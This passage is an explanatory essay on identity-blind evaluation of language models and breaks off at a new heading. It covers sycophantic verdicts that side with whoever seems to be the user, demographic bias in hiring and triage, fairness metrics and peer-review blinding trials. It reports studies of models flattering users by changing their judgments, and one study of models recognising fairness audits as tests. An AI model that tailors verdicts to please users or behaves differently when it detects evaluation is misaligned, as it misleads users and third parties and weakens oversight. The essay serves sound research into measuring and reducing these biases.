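# Identity-blind evaluation of language models: testing and reducing judgments that shift with the user

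## What an identity-blind evaluation is

In an identity-blind evaluation, the evaluator judges a case without being told who is asking or whose case it is. Universities do this when they replace the names on exam scripts with numbers. Researchers now try the same with language models, because a model's judgment of an essay or a quarrel can change depending on who the user appears to be and what they seem to want to hear.

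Suppose two flatmates disagree about the washing-up. One scrubs every pan straight after dinner and expects the same of the other, who leaves the dishes to soak overnight. Each writes a paragraph giving their side, and the paragraphs agree on the facts. The scrubber pastes both into a chatbot under the headings "my side" and "their side" and asks whom it would side with. It picks the scrubber. If the headings are swapped so that the soaker seems to be asking, the chatbot picks the soaker, even though both accounts are unchanged. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes of this kind and found that the two models they tested on average favoured whichever party was labelled as the user. They also ran every dispute with the accounts in both orders, since a model may favour whichever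 comes first.

We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing who is right about the dishes. The model read the same two paragraphs both times. Only the flatmate asking the question changed, and that has no bearing on how long a pan may soak. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, make a similar point about conflicts that a model hears first from one party and then from the other. They argue that a model that clears each party in turn has made inconsistent moral judgments. In their design the model sees one account at a time, so differences between the accounts could explain its judgments. They can't in the flatmates' case, because the model reads both accounts each time.

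The label showing which flatmate is the user is only weak evidence about who is right. One could argue that the person who seeks an outside opinion is probably the more reasonable of the two, but that concerns character, and the question was about dishes. A judge who relied on the label would rule for whichever flatmate asked first.

In practice, each flatmate may consult the chatbot privately and get an answer that favours them. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those whose model took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

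Developers accept the standard, at least on paper. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user. Under a separate heading on fairness it gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who hand in the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem. A model that gives Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 has broken the rule. (OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

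### What the model has to go on

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) explains that many then train it further, often with human ratings, to give the kind of response people prefer.

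The prompt is the text a user sends. The context is everything the model has available when it computes its answer, including the prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation, any instructions from the company that runs the app, and any notes the app has stored about the user. Much of the context is hidden from the user. The context matters for blinding because a fact that is absent from it cannot affect the verdict unless the model can infer that fact from the rest.

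People increasingly ask models to evaluate things, and researchers call a model in this role a judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge's output as a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes judges that score one text against set criteria from judges that compare two texts and choose one. A model that marks Maria's proof is the first kind of judge, and the flatmates' chatbot is the second.

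### Three things that can move the verdict

A judgment is user-tailored if it changes with the user's perceived identity, preferences or stated stance while the merits of the case stay the same. Any one of these user factors can change the judgment on its own.

Perceived identity is who the user appears to be. The cue can be a name, an occupation or a whole self-description. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) cites a test prompt whose fictional user is a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT. The cue can also come from an earlier conversation, because ChatGPT can store a name from one chat and use it in later ones.

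Suppose a user's saved profile says they love working from home, and the user asks for an assessment of a plan to bring staff back to the office. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to check whether that preference influenced the assessment. A grader compares the assessment with a generic response and scores the preference's influence from 5 (no substantive effect) down to 1 (the answer leans heavily the user's way or mentions the preference outright). The generic response is the blind baseline, meaning the verdict a model gives when the identity information is absent from its input.

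A stated stance is the user's own opinion on the question being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a definition of the electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad".

It is useful to test the effects of a user's stated opinion and a user's profile separately, because a model can be steady under one and weak under the other. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports testing nine models on philosophy exam questions. When the user offered an opinion, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on average. With a user profile in the context as well, it fell by 15 points, and for eight of the nine models the profile made no significant difference to how often they agreed with a mistaken user. Varying only the profile would have missed most of the problem. Training may also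 affect different biases in different ways. Batzner and colleagues recount the view that training on human approval makes models tend to agree with users, yet Eloundou and colleagues found that biases linked to the user's name were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the later stage of training than before it.

The usual term in this literature is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user or say what the user seems to want to hear. Sycophancy and user-tailored judgment overlap, but each can occur without the other. If Maria is the one asking, her lost half-mark is user-tailored, but it flatters nobody. A chatbot can also flatter a user without changing its verdict, for instance by telling the soaker that the irritation is understandable and then ruling for the scrubber. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the judgment shifts, from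 social sycophancy, where it need not. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise does not count warmth and politeness alone as sycophancy. Identity-blind evaluation concerns changes in the ruling, not differences in tone between users, though those may also be a problem.

The condition that the merits stay the same is hard to meet because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. If a plumber tells a chatbot that a leak comes from the valve, that is a reason to think it does. Tests commonly add a user's opinion to a prompt and count every changed answer as sycophancy, but *BASIL* (2025) objects that some of those changes may be reasonable responses to new evidence. The experiments in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggest that sycophancy and reasonable updating are also linked inside the models, since an intervention that reduced sycophancy also made models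 less ready to accept corrections from reliable sources. Identity itself is sometimes relevant too, and OpenAI's fairness rule makes an exception for cases such as legal age limits. The flatmates are a good example because the prompt includes both accounts whoever is asking, so swapping the user adds almost nothing that could justify a different judgment.

### Users and third parties

The user is a party to the washing-up dispute, but users often ask about cases in which they are not a party. When a recruiter asks a model to rank applicants, or an editor asks it to assess a manuscript, the applicants or the author have the most at stake. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and fairness towards the people a system ranks "third-person fairness". They note that most earlier research on fair algorithms concerned third parties such as loan applicants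 and defendants. They studied users because people may well use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

Most methods for blind evaluation were developed for judgments about third parties, such as job applicants, and they do not transfer cleanly to judgments that shift with the user. A clerk can cross out an applicant's name because it sits in a known place on a document, but a user's identity can turn up anywhere in the context, including in the word "my". The likely cause of a shift also differs. A model that has learned to win approval may shift its judgment to please the user, whereas the applicant is not in the conversation, so the concern there is prejudice learned from the training text. Shifts in advice are also harder to measure, because researchers can count yes-or-no hiring decisions, while much of what a chatbot tells its user contains no single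 verdict.

Some cases belong to both groups. A student who asks for a mark on their own essay is both the user and the author being judged. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a user named Lakisha who asks a chatbot to help write a reference for someone named Emily. The reply affects Lakisha, Emily and the employer.

### Hiding identity and varying it

Double-blind review comes from academic publishing. A journal sends a manuscript to referees, researchers in the same field who advise on whether to publish it. In single-blind review, the referee sees the author's name, but the author doesn't see the referee's. In double-blind review, neither sees the other's name. A referee who can't see a famous name or an obscure university has to judge the paper itself. Referees sometimes guess who the author is, and whether the practice changes their verdicts has to be tested in trials, but the reasoning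 behind it doesn't depend on how a name would have affected the referee's judgment.

The correspondence audit comes from research on discrimination and deliberately includes identity cues. Researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, then count the replies. *What's in a Name?* (2024) dates the wider tradition of audit studies to the civil rights movement. In the face-to-face version, trained testers apply for the job or the flat themselves, but they can't be matched as closely as written applications. In the best-known correspondence audit, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than distinctly Black-sounding ones. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to language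 models.

An audit of employers depends on the employers not knowing they are being tested, and it is no longer safe to assume that models don't know. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models sets of applications that were identical except for the name, then asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the models described it in their own words as a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers spread the names across applications of varying quality, that figure fell to 2%, so a carefully designed audit can still go unnoticed.

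Double-blind review is mainly a remedy. The editor receives opinions that referees formed without knowing whose paper it was, and never finds out what they would have written if they had known. The hiring audit is a test that can show that names matter to employers, but it does nothing for the next real applicant. A journal can also test the effect of names by sending some papers out with them and some without, but that means running an experiment on top of ordinary reviewing.

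This takes little extra work with a language model. Swapping the flatmates' headings makes a paired test, which, like a small correspondence audit, compares the verdicts on two prompts that are identical except for one identity cue. Christian and Mazor also ran their disputes under neutral headings such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", which gives a blind baseline. Comparing the baseline with the verdict under "my side" tests whether the label changes the judgment, and acting on the baseline removes the label's influence. If the chatbot rules for each flatmate in turn, the swap shows that the label mattered but not which ruling it distorted. Comparing each ruling with the blind verdict can show which one changed. The blind verdict may still be a poor judgment about washing-up, since blinding guarantees only that the label played no part in it.

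### Running the model again

Identity-blind evaluation depends on a model's ability to judge the same case again without the identifying information. A person who has read the name on an application cannot go back to not knowing it. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, in which people who have learned a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when experimenters tell them to correct for the error or pay them to act as if they did not know. An organisation can hide the name from a second person and compare the two opinions, but the two people will also differ in many other ways. Similarly, audits of employers can establish a pattern across thousands of applications, but not whether the name caused any particular rejection.

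A researcher can remove the identity information from a case and run the same model on it in a new context, where the model has no record of its earlier judgment. This lets the researcher measure bias in a single decision, which Christian and Mazor consider impossible with people.

The second run is an imperfect comparison because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers even when the user stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues therefore compare many responses to each prompt instead of one pair. Turning the randomness down does not fully eliminate the variation. Christian and Mazor set it to zero for GPT-4.1, one of their two models, but its probabilities still varied enough that they averaged 50 calls.

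The new context must also leave out the earlier conversation. If a user asks a chatbot to forget which flatmate they are, that information is still in the conversation. Klem and Peters point out that consumer apps often add their own instructions and memory to what the user types, and when they tested prompts in one of these apps, they opened a new conversation for each. A user who wants a blind second opinion would have to do the same, with the app's memory switched off. Long exchanges are harder to make blind. Eloundou and colleagues ran into this problem when they replayed stored chats under different names, because once the chatbot's first reply changes, the user's later messages might have been different too. A flatmate who has argued with a chatbot for twenty messages can get a blind answer to the opening question, but not a blind version of the argument that followed.

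## What hiding identity can and cannot do, and how the shift is measured

Removing a name stops a model from reacting to the name, but the model may still react to the person's sex or race if other details in the text reveal them. For some questions, it should take these into account. A doctor looking for the cause of abdominal pain needs to know the patient's sex, for example, while a recruiter doesn't need to know an applicant's.

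### How identity reaches a verdict

Suppose a model scores a woman's application for an accounting job. The score may depend on her first name or the word "she", or on a detail that tends to go with being a woman, such as a season in a women's football league. Her sex may also have shaped her career. If she has fewer years of experience because she took time out to raise children, the model may mark her down for the missing years, just as it would a man with the same gap.

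Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, turn these routes into quantities that an auditor can estimate. The total effect of sex is the difference between the average score if every applicant were a woman and the average if every applicant were a man, including changes in everything that follows from sex. They split this total into a direct effect, an effect through education and work experience, and an effect through proxies such as name and address, which together add up to the total. The split follows American employment law, under which an employer may be able to defend a gap that comes from job-related qualifications but not one that comes from an address. Yu and colleagues say that the way they sort details into qualifications and proxies is one plausible choice. Classifying the career gap, for example, requires a judgment that no calculation can settle about whether missing years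 are a fair reason for a lower score or a penalty for motherhood.

Deleting the name and pronouns removes the direct evidence of the applicant's identity. A redactor who spots the football league can delete that proxy too, though others may remain. The qualifications stay, so a blind model still gives the applicant a lower score for her shorter career. An employer who thinks this is unfair needs a remedy other than hiding identity.

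Redaction also hides identity when it should affect the answer. In *Prompting Fairness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the example of medical treatment, where a model should take gender into account. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the American military draft, which applies only to men. They tested ten models on questions where the right answer may differ between groups, and warn that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire on such questions.

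Hiding identity can lower a model's agreement with human raters. The medical audit *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models pairs of emergency-department cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. It left prostate, ovarian and similar complaints out of the pairs because swapping the sex there makes no clinical sense. A blind version removed name, sex and age together, although age matters in an emergency department. With these details removed, DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement with the human ratings fell from 0.535 to 0.446, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini-3-Flash's fell only from 0.598 to 0.584.

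### The objection to leaving identity out

Computer scientists call omitting the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines this as the view that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes, such as race or sex, in making its decision. The problem is that almost any system can meet this standard. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a Facebook user who deletes the fields for their sex and the sex they are interested in. This almost surely fails to hide the user's sexual orientation, because their friends' preferences can reveal it. Dwork and colleagues call such remaining information redundant encodings. A company can use them to discriminate on purpose, and an algorithm can discriminate through them without anyone knowing they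 exist.

Dwork and colleagues propose instead that a system treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) measure how much persons x and y differ for the task, from 0 for no difference upwards, and let M(x) be the system's probabilities for each possible verdict on person x. The distance between M(x) and M(y) may not exceed d(x, y), so two equally creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues concede that agreeing on d is the hard part. A paired test avoids this problem because its two prompts differ only in a cue that the tester has already judged irrelevant, so d is 0 and the two sets of probabilities should match.

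Kusner and colleagues start from a different comparison. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write A for the group, x for everything else on file, and Ŷ(a′) for the decision the person would have received had their group been a′. The condition is

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, A = a)

for every decision y and every alternative group a′. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual group is a.

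Their example of a car insurer shows how leaving race out can create unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone never uses race, but it still overcharges that group. In the simplest version, a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness plus a fixed extra amount for members of the group. The insurer could work out each driver's aggressiveness by subtracting the extra amount, but only if it knew who was in the group.

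This standard is stricter than a paired test. In the insurance example, changing someone's race also changes the likely colour of their car, whereas a paired test changes one cue and keeps the rest of the text fixed. A model could therefore pass every name-swap test and still discriminate through proxies. The standard is also harder to apply. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone has to choose which counterfactual world to compare with. In the accountant's case, they would have to decide whether she would have taken those years out if she had been a man. This difficulty mostly disappears in the flatmates' case, because swapping the user leaves both accounts unchanged.

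Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to a simpler definition. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that it is basically equivalent to requiring that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The two clearly differ in a paired test, since a model can approve both groups equally often while reversing its verdict on many individuals when only their stated group changes.

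### When blinding hurts the group it should help

Hiding identity removes its effect on a judgment, whether that effect helped or hurt the person being judged. If a judge who could see identity was favouring a group, hiding it leaves members of that group worse off, as happened in a French trial of anonymous résumés. The same could happen with language models. Both models that Christian and Mazor tested tended to favour Black people in decisions such as loans and promotions, and continued to do so when told not to discriminate. A bank that hid race from these models would remove that advantage. Whether that would make the bank fairer depends on whether the advantage was an error or a deserved correction.

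Taking identity into account sometimes corrects a judgment. Dwork and colleagues mention that some American colleges add points to the admission test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. As with the red cars, if those scores understate what the students can do, a college that cannot see who is disadvantaged will underrate them.

A score can also be noisy without being too low on average. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) uses a simple economic model from Aigner and Cain (1977), in which the score S equals ability plus random error. Under the usual assumption that ability and error both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's ability is m + r(S − m), where m is the group's average and r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. The noisier the score, the closer the estimate should stay to the group's average.

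Suppose two groups both average 60, but r is 0.8 for one and only 0.5 for the other, perhaps because committees have less experience evaluating minority candidates, as *Soft Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment* (2020) suggests. A judge who can't see the group has to use one value for everyone, say 0.65.

| Candidate from the noisily scored group | Sighted estimate | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|
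| Scores 40 | 50 | 47 |
| Scores 80 | 70 | 73 |

If the bar is 48, the sighted judge accepts the candidate who scored 40 and the blind judge rejects them. If the bar is 72, only the blind judge accepts the candidate who scored 80. So hiding the group hurts its members when the bar is low and helps them when it is high, even though neither judge is prejudiced.

Hiding the group may also make no difference. In the theoretical model of *Ban The Box?* (2022), it can matter only if the employer would otherwise treat the two groups differently after the same test result. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* reaches a similar conclusion for a model where other details on file already account for the group difference in ability. In that model, more precise information about the lower-scoring group does narrow the gap.

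### A user's opinion as evidence

Hiding a user's opinion can throw away evidence, as it would with the plumber who blamed a leak on the valve.

Suppose a model puts the chance that the valve is to blame at 40%, and the user then writes that it is the valve. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it needs two more numbers: how often this user would blame the valve if the valve were at fault, and how often if it were not. For an experienced plumber these might be 90% and 30%. The new probability is

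(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67%.

A model that moves from 40% to 67% was right to change its verdict because of what the user thinks. An opinion counts as evidence only to the extent that the user would have been less likely to offer it if it were false. A user who blames the valve for every leak is 100% likely to blame it whether or not it is at fault, so the probability that it is at fault stays at 40%.

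Self-interest often removes that link. A flatmate who says "I'm in the right" would probably say so whether or not it was true. A flatmate who says "I think I was wrong" deserves more attention, since people seldom volunteer that without cause. In matters of taste, there may be no fact for the opinion to track. A student's fondness for their own poem does not make it better, although it does matter if the student asks which poem to read at a wedding. A user with no special knowledge also adds little when the model has the same material. If both are looking at the same proof, "I think it's fine" should hardly affect the mark, unless the user is good at spotting errors in proofs.

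*BASIL* asks a model for its initial estimate and for the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule, calculates what the updated estimate should be, and compares that with the one the model gives. This tests whether the model's estimates are consistent with each other, so it works on moral questions with no agreed answer. To isolate the user's influence, *BASIL* also compares the model's estimate when an unnamed third party predicts an outcome with its estimate when the user makes the same prediction. It counts the extra shift as sycophancy and finds it in several models. The comparison is less convincing where the user knows more than a stranger would, such as when the user is standing in front of a leaking tap, because the user's prediction then deserves more weight.

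*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives reason to think that much of the shift is a crude response to evidence. Its experiments added a claim for a wrong option to questions that four recent models had answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often still as the source's stated accuracy rose. They also shifted about as far towards the user's mistake when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. The user still had some influence, because an unsupported claim shifted the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

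The same experiments show why a tester shouldn't simply reward the model that changes its answers least. Claude Opus 5 looks less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 partly because it is less responsive to suggestions in general. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct in half of those questions.

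A blinded verdict, given without the user's opinion, is not automatically the better one. A more careful redaction would keep the evidence but hide that it came from the user, by changing "I'm a plumber and I think it's the valve" to "a plumber thinks it's the valve". Researchers who study debates between models make a similar distinction, using a formula that separates a model's beliefs from the weight it gives to an answer's source.

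### Net gap, flip rate and McNemar's test

Suppose a researcher puts 1,000 disputes like the flatmates' to a chatbot twice, first under neutral headings and then with one party's account headed "my side". These are the invented results:

| | Labelled verdict: for the user | Labelled verdict: against the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind verdict: for the same party** | 460 | 40 |
| **Blind verdict: against that party** | 60 | 440 |

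The party wins 500 disputes in the blind run and 520 as the user. The net gap, the difference in favourable verdicts between the two conditions, is 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points. But 100 verdicts changed, 60 towards the user and 40 away, so the flip rate is 10%. Both figures are needed because the net gap omits the 80 flips that cancelled out, and the flip rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. Like the flip rate, the "Unfairness Score" in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) counts changes, as the share of people whose predicted label would change with their group.

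The two measures can rank models differently. In the emergency-department audit, Nemotron-3-Super changed the urgency level in 43.8% of pairs, but those changes disadvantaged the woman slightly less often than the man, at a ratio of 0.92 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed it in only 12.0% of pairs, but those changes disadvantaged the woman more often, at a ratio of 2.15 to 1. A hospital worried that women will wait too long has more reason to be concerned about DeepSeek, though it would be unlikely to want Nemotron either.

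McNemar's test shows whether a split such as 60 to 40 is more lopsided than chance would usually produce. It ignores the 900 verdicts that stayed the same. If the label had no tendency to push verdicts one way, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61.

The 1 is a continuity correction, needed because flips come in whole numbers while the reference curve is smooth. If a fair coin decided the direction of each flip, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The result falls just short of that usual threshold, but without the correction it would be 4.00 and would pass. When the correction decides the outcome, it is sensible to collect more disputes. The same proportions in 2,000 disputes would give a statistic of 7.6.

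### Flips that would have happened anyway

Now suppose the researcher sends the blind version of every dispute again, word for word, and 70 of the 1,000 verdicts flip. The 10% flip rate no longer shows that the label altered one verdict in ten, because 7% of verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. Subtracting these 70 flips from the original 100 gives a rough estimate of 30 flips caused by the label. It is only rough because random variation can also reverse a flip that the label would have caused, and another set of repeats might easily produce 60 or 80 flips.

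The net gap is more reliable because random flips are equally likely to go either way, so they cancel on average. The best estimate of the lean towards the user is still 2 points, though random flips make that lean harder to detect. The researcher could run each version many times and compare the averages, which would reduce the random variation but not any real lean.

The amount of random variation differs greatly between models. When Young and Matthews ran 500 cases through Gemini twice, 0.4% of the answers changed. Their blind condition gives some evidence about the other models, because removing name, age and sex should leave the two versions of each pair almost identical. In that condition, Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, which suggests that the identity details had caused nearly all its flips. DeepSeek's flip rate barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, but the flips no longer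 went mainly against women. Nemotron's rose to 63.5%. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek and Nemotron often answer the same text differently, although Young and Matthews repeated identical prompts only with Gemini. Random variation doesn't explain why DeepSeek's flips again leaned against women, by 1.25 to 1, when they hid name and sex but kept age. Young and Matthews attribute that lean to age.

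Repeating the prompt is not a sufficient control for a name swap, because the swap also changes the wording, and models react even to changes of wording that don't alter the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the model's answers, while paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. They also re-examined an earlier study of medical advice, which covered 24 combinations of two models, three questions about each patient and four kinds of edit. The edit had more effect than repetition alone in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those its effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase of similar length. Layout can also have a larger effect than the identity cue. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that reordering the answer options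 flipped between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

A paraphrase is a demanding control because rewording a medical case can slightly change its meaning, so a gender effect has to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording, and a real gender effect may still exist. Many researchers skip such checks. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed fairness studies of hiring tools and found that 75% of results came with no estimate of variability.

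### Shifts too small to flip a verdict

If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, its verdict is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't capture the change. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Zero means the two are equally likely, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The difference in log-odds between two conditions is called the logit difference.

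Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then changed the gender in each. Changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Yet making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average. Few answers flipped because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for a half-unit shift to change the answer. A bias of that size would matter more in close cases. Some companies do not release the probabilities needed to calculate log-odds, so testers have to count flips instead.

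The mean absolute distance from the blind baseline is the average size of the logit difference between the sighted and blind verdicts, ignoring its sign. In Christian and Mazor's yes-or-no decisions about people, adding race and gender moved Qwen2.5-7B by 1.34 logits on average and GPT-4.1 by 3.85. A model that started at even odds would be 79% sure after the first shift and 98% sure after the second. Ignoring the sign keeps opposite shifts from canceling, so a shift of 2 logits up in one case and 2 down in another averages to 2 rather than 0.

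Random movement also never cancels in this measure, so it needs a noise check more than the net gap does. Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from an earlier collection that Yang and colleagues re-tested on two other models. In that re-test, mentioning a person's race shifted the log-odds by as much as one unit, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons could be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. Some of the 1.34 and 3.85 may likewise come from changed wording, such as "she" in place of "they". Christian and Mazor also found that the answers were systematically more favourable for some groups than for others, which is harder to explain as noise.

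## Trials that hid authors from peer reviewers

In 1982, Peters and Ceci published a test of peer review in which they had resubmitted twelve prestigious papers to the journals that had already printed them, using invented names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors and reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, point out that the result also raised doubts about whether reviewers would reach the same decision twice, whatever name was on the paper. They cite a later experiment at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, which implied that a second round of selection would have accepted only 38% to 64% of the same papers.

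Measuring how much the invented names mattered requires a comparison group that saw the original ones. A randomised trial includes such a group. The editor randomly chooses which reviewers see the names, or which papers carry them, so a consistent difference between the two sets of verdicts can be attributed to the names.

### Famous authors and well-known institutions

Between 1987 and 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports that referees who couldn't see authors' names were more critical, and that the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed. Authors at the top and lowest-ranked universities did about equally well either way, while those at institutions ranked in between did better when referees could see their names. Simple deference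 to prestige doesn't explain this pattern, since it should have helped authors at the top universities most.

The journal still adopted double-blind review. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes the journal's Orley Ashenfelter, who believed that the editors voted for it because the trial had shown that the refereeing method affected which papers were accepted, even though it was unclear which authors benefited from having their names shown.

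Kanu Okike, a physician in Hawaii, and colleagues gave every reviewer the same paper, so that differences between papers couldn't affect the results. They invented a study of communication during surgery and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. They also put in five subtle errors to give reviewers something to criticise, according to Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). An orthopaedics journal sent the paper out, and 119 reviewers returned a report. The 62 who had seen the names were clearly more favourable. Tomkins and colleagues put the difference at 1.14 on the log-odds scale, so the names roughly tripled the odds of a good verdict. The journal had told its reviewers that a study was coming and let them opt out, as Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review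 and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports, but the names still seem to have influenced them.

A larger trial of the same kind used a real paper by two economists at the same institute. Vernon Smith had a Nobel Prize and about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a finance journal, and collected 534 reports. They kept the paper off the internet until the trial was over, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. Each received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no author.

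| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The blind verdict shows that the names worked in both directions. Smith's name halved the rejections, and Inoua's added 17 percentage points.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the figures and tables. A good track record, such as a Nobel Prize, might justify some trust in what a reviewer can't check, like whether the authors ran their analysis with care, but reviewers could judge the figures and tables for themselves.

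Many journals name the author in the invitation to review. When Huber and colleagues did this, the reviewers who agreed to read a paper by Inoua were milder than average. The paper still did worse under Inoua's name than under blind review, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Smith's advantage remained. The study used only one paper and compared a very prominent author with a novice, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a moderately well-known professor.

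Tomkins and colleagues tested ordinary submissions to the 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM). They split the reviewers at random into two pools, only one of which could see who the authors were, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each pool. They used the blind pool's scores as a measure of a paper's quality. Among papers that the blind reviewers had rated equally, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review from the sighted pool by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company, such as Google or Microsoft, by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have had an even chance of a positive review, these effects would raise that chance to 62%, 61% and 68%, respectively.

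These multipliers are probably too high. The scores of two blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the scores will capture only part of the difference, and the analysis will attribute the rest to fame. Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for. Those who saw names bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for blind reviewers, and favoured top institutions, so they may have ended up with papers they already liked. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, mentions a later paper that raised concerns about the trial's design and statistics. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the trials that used a single manuscript, where quality cannot differ.

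Other trials are less consistent. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, lists ten randomised trials at journals, seven of them in medicine, and notes that most showed no effect of hiding the authors. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) reports that in one 1994 medical trial, more productive authors did better when reviewers could not see who they were. By contrast, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment that put 530 conference submissions through both kinds of review, in which single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior coauthors. The trials with the clearest effects used very famous names. Several of the medical trials set out to measure review quality, not bias, so their null results are weaker evidence about prestige than their number suggests.

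### Gender, country and race

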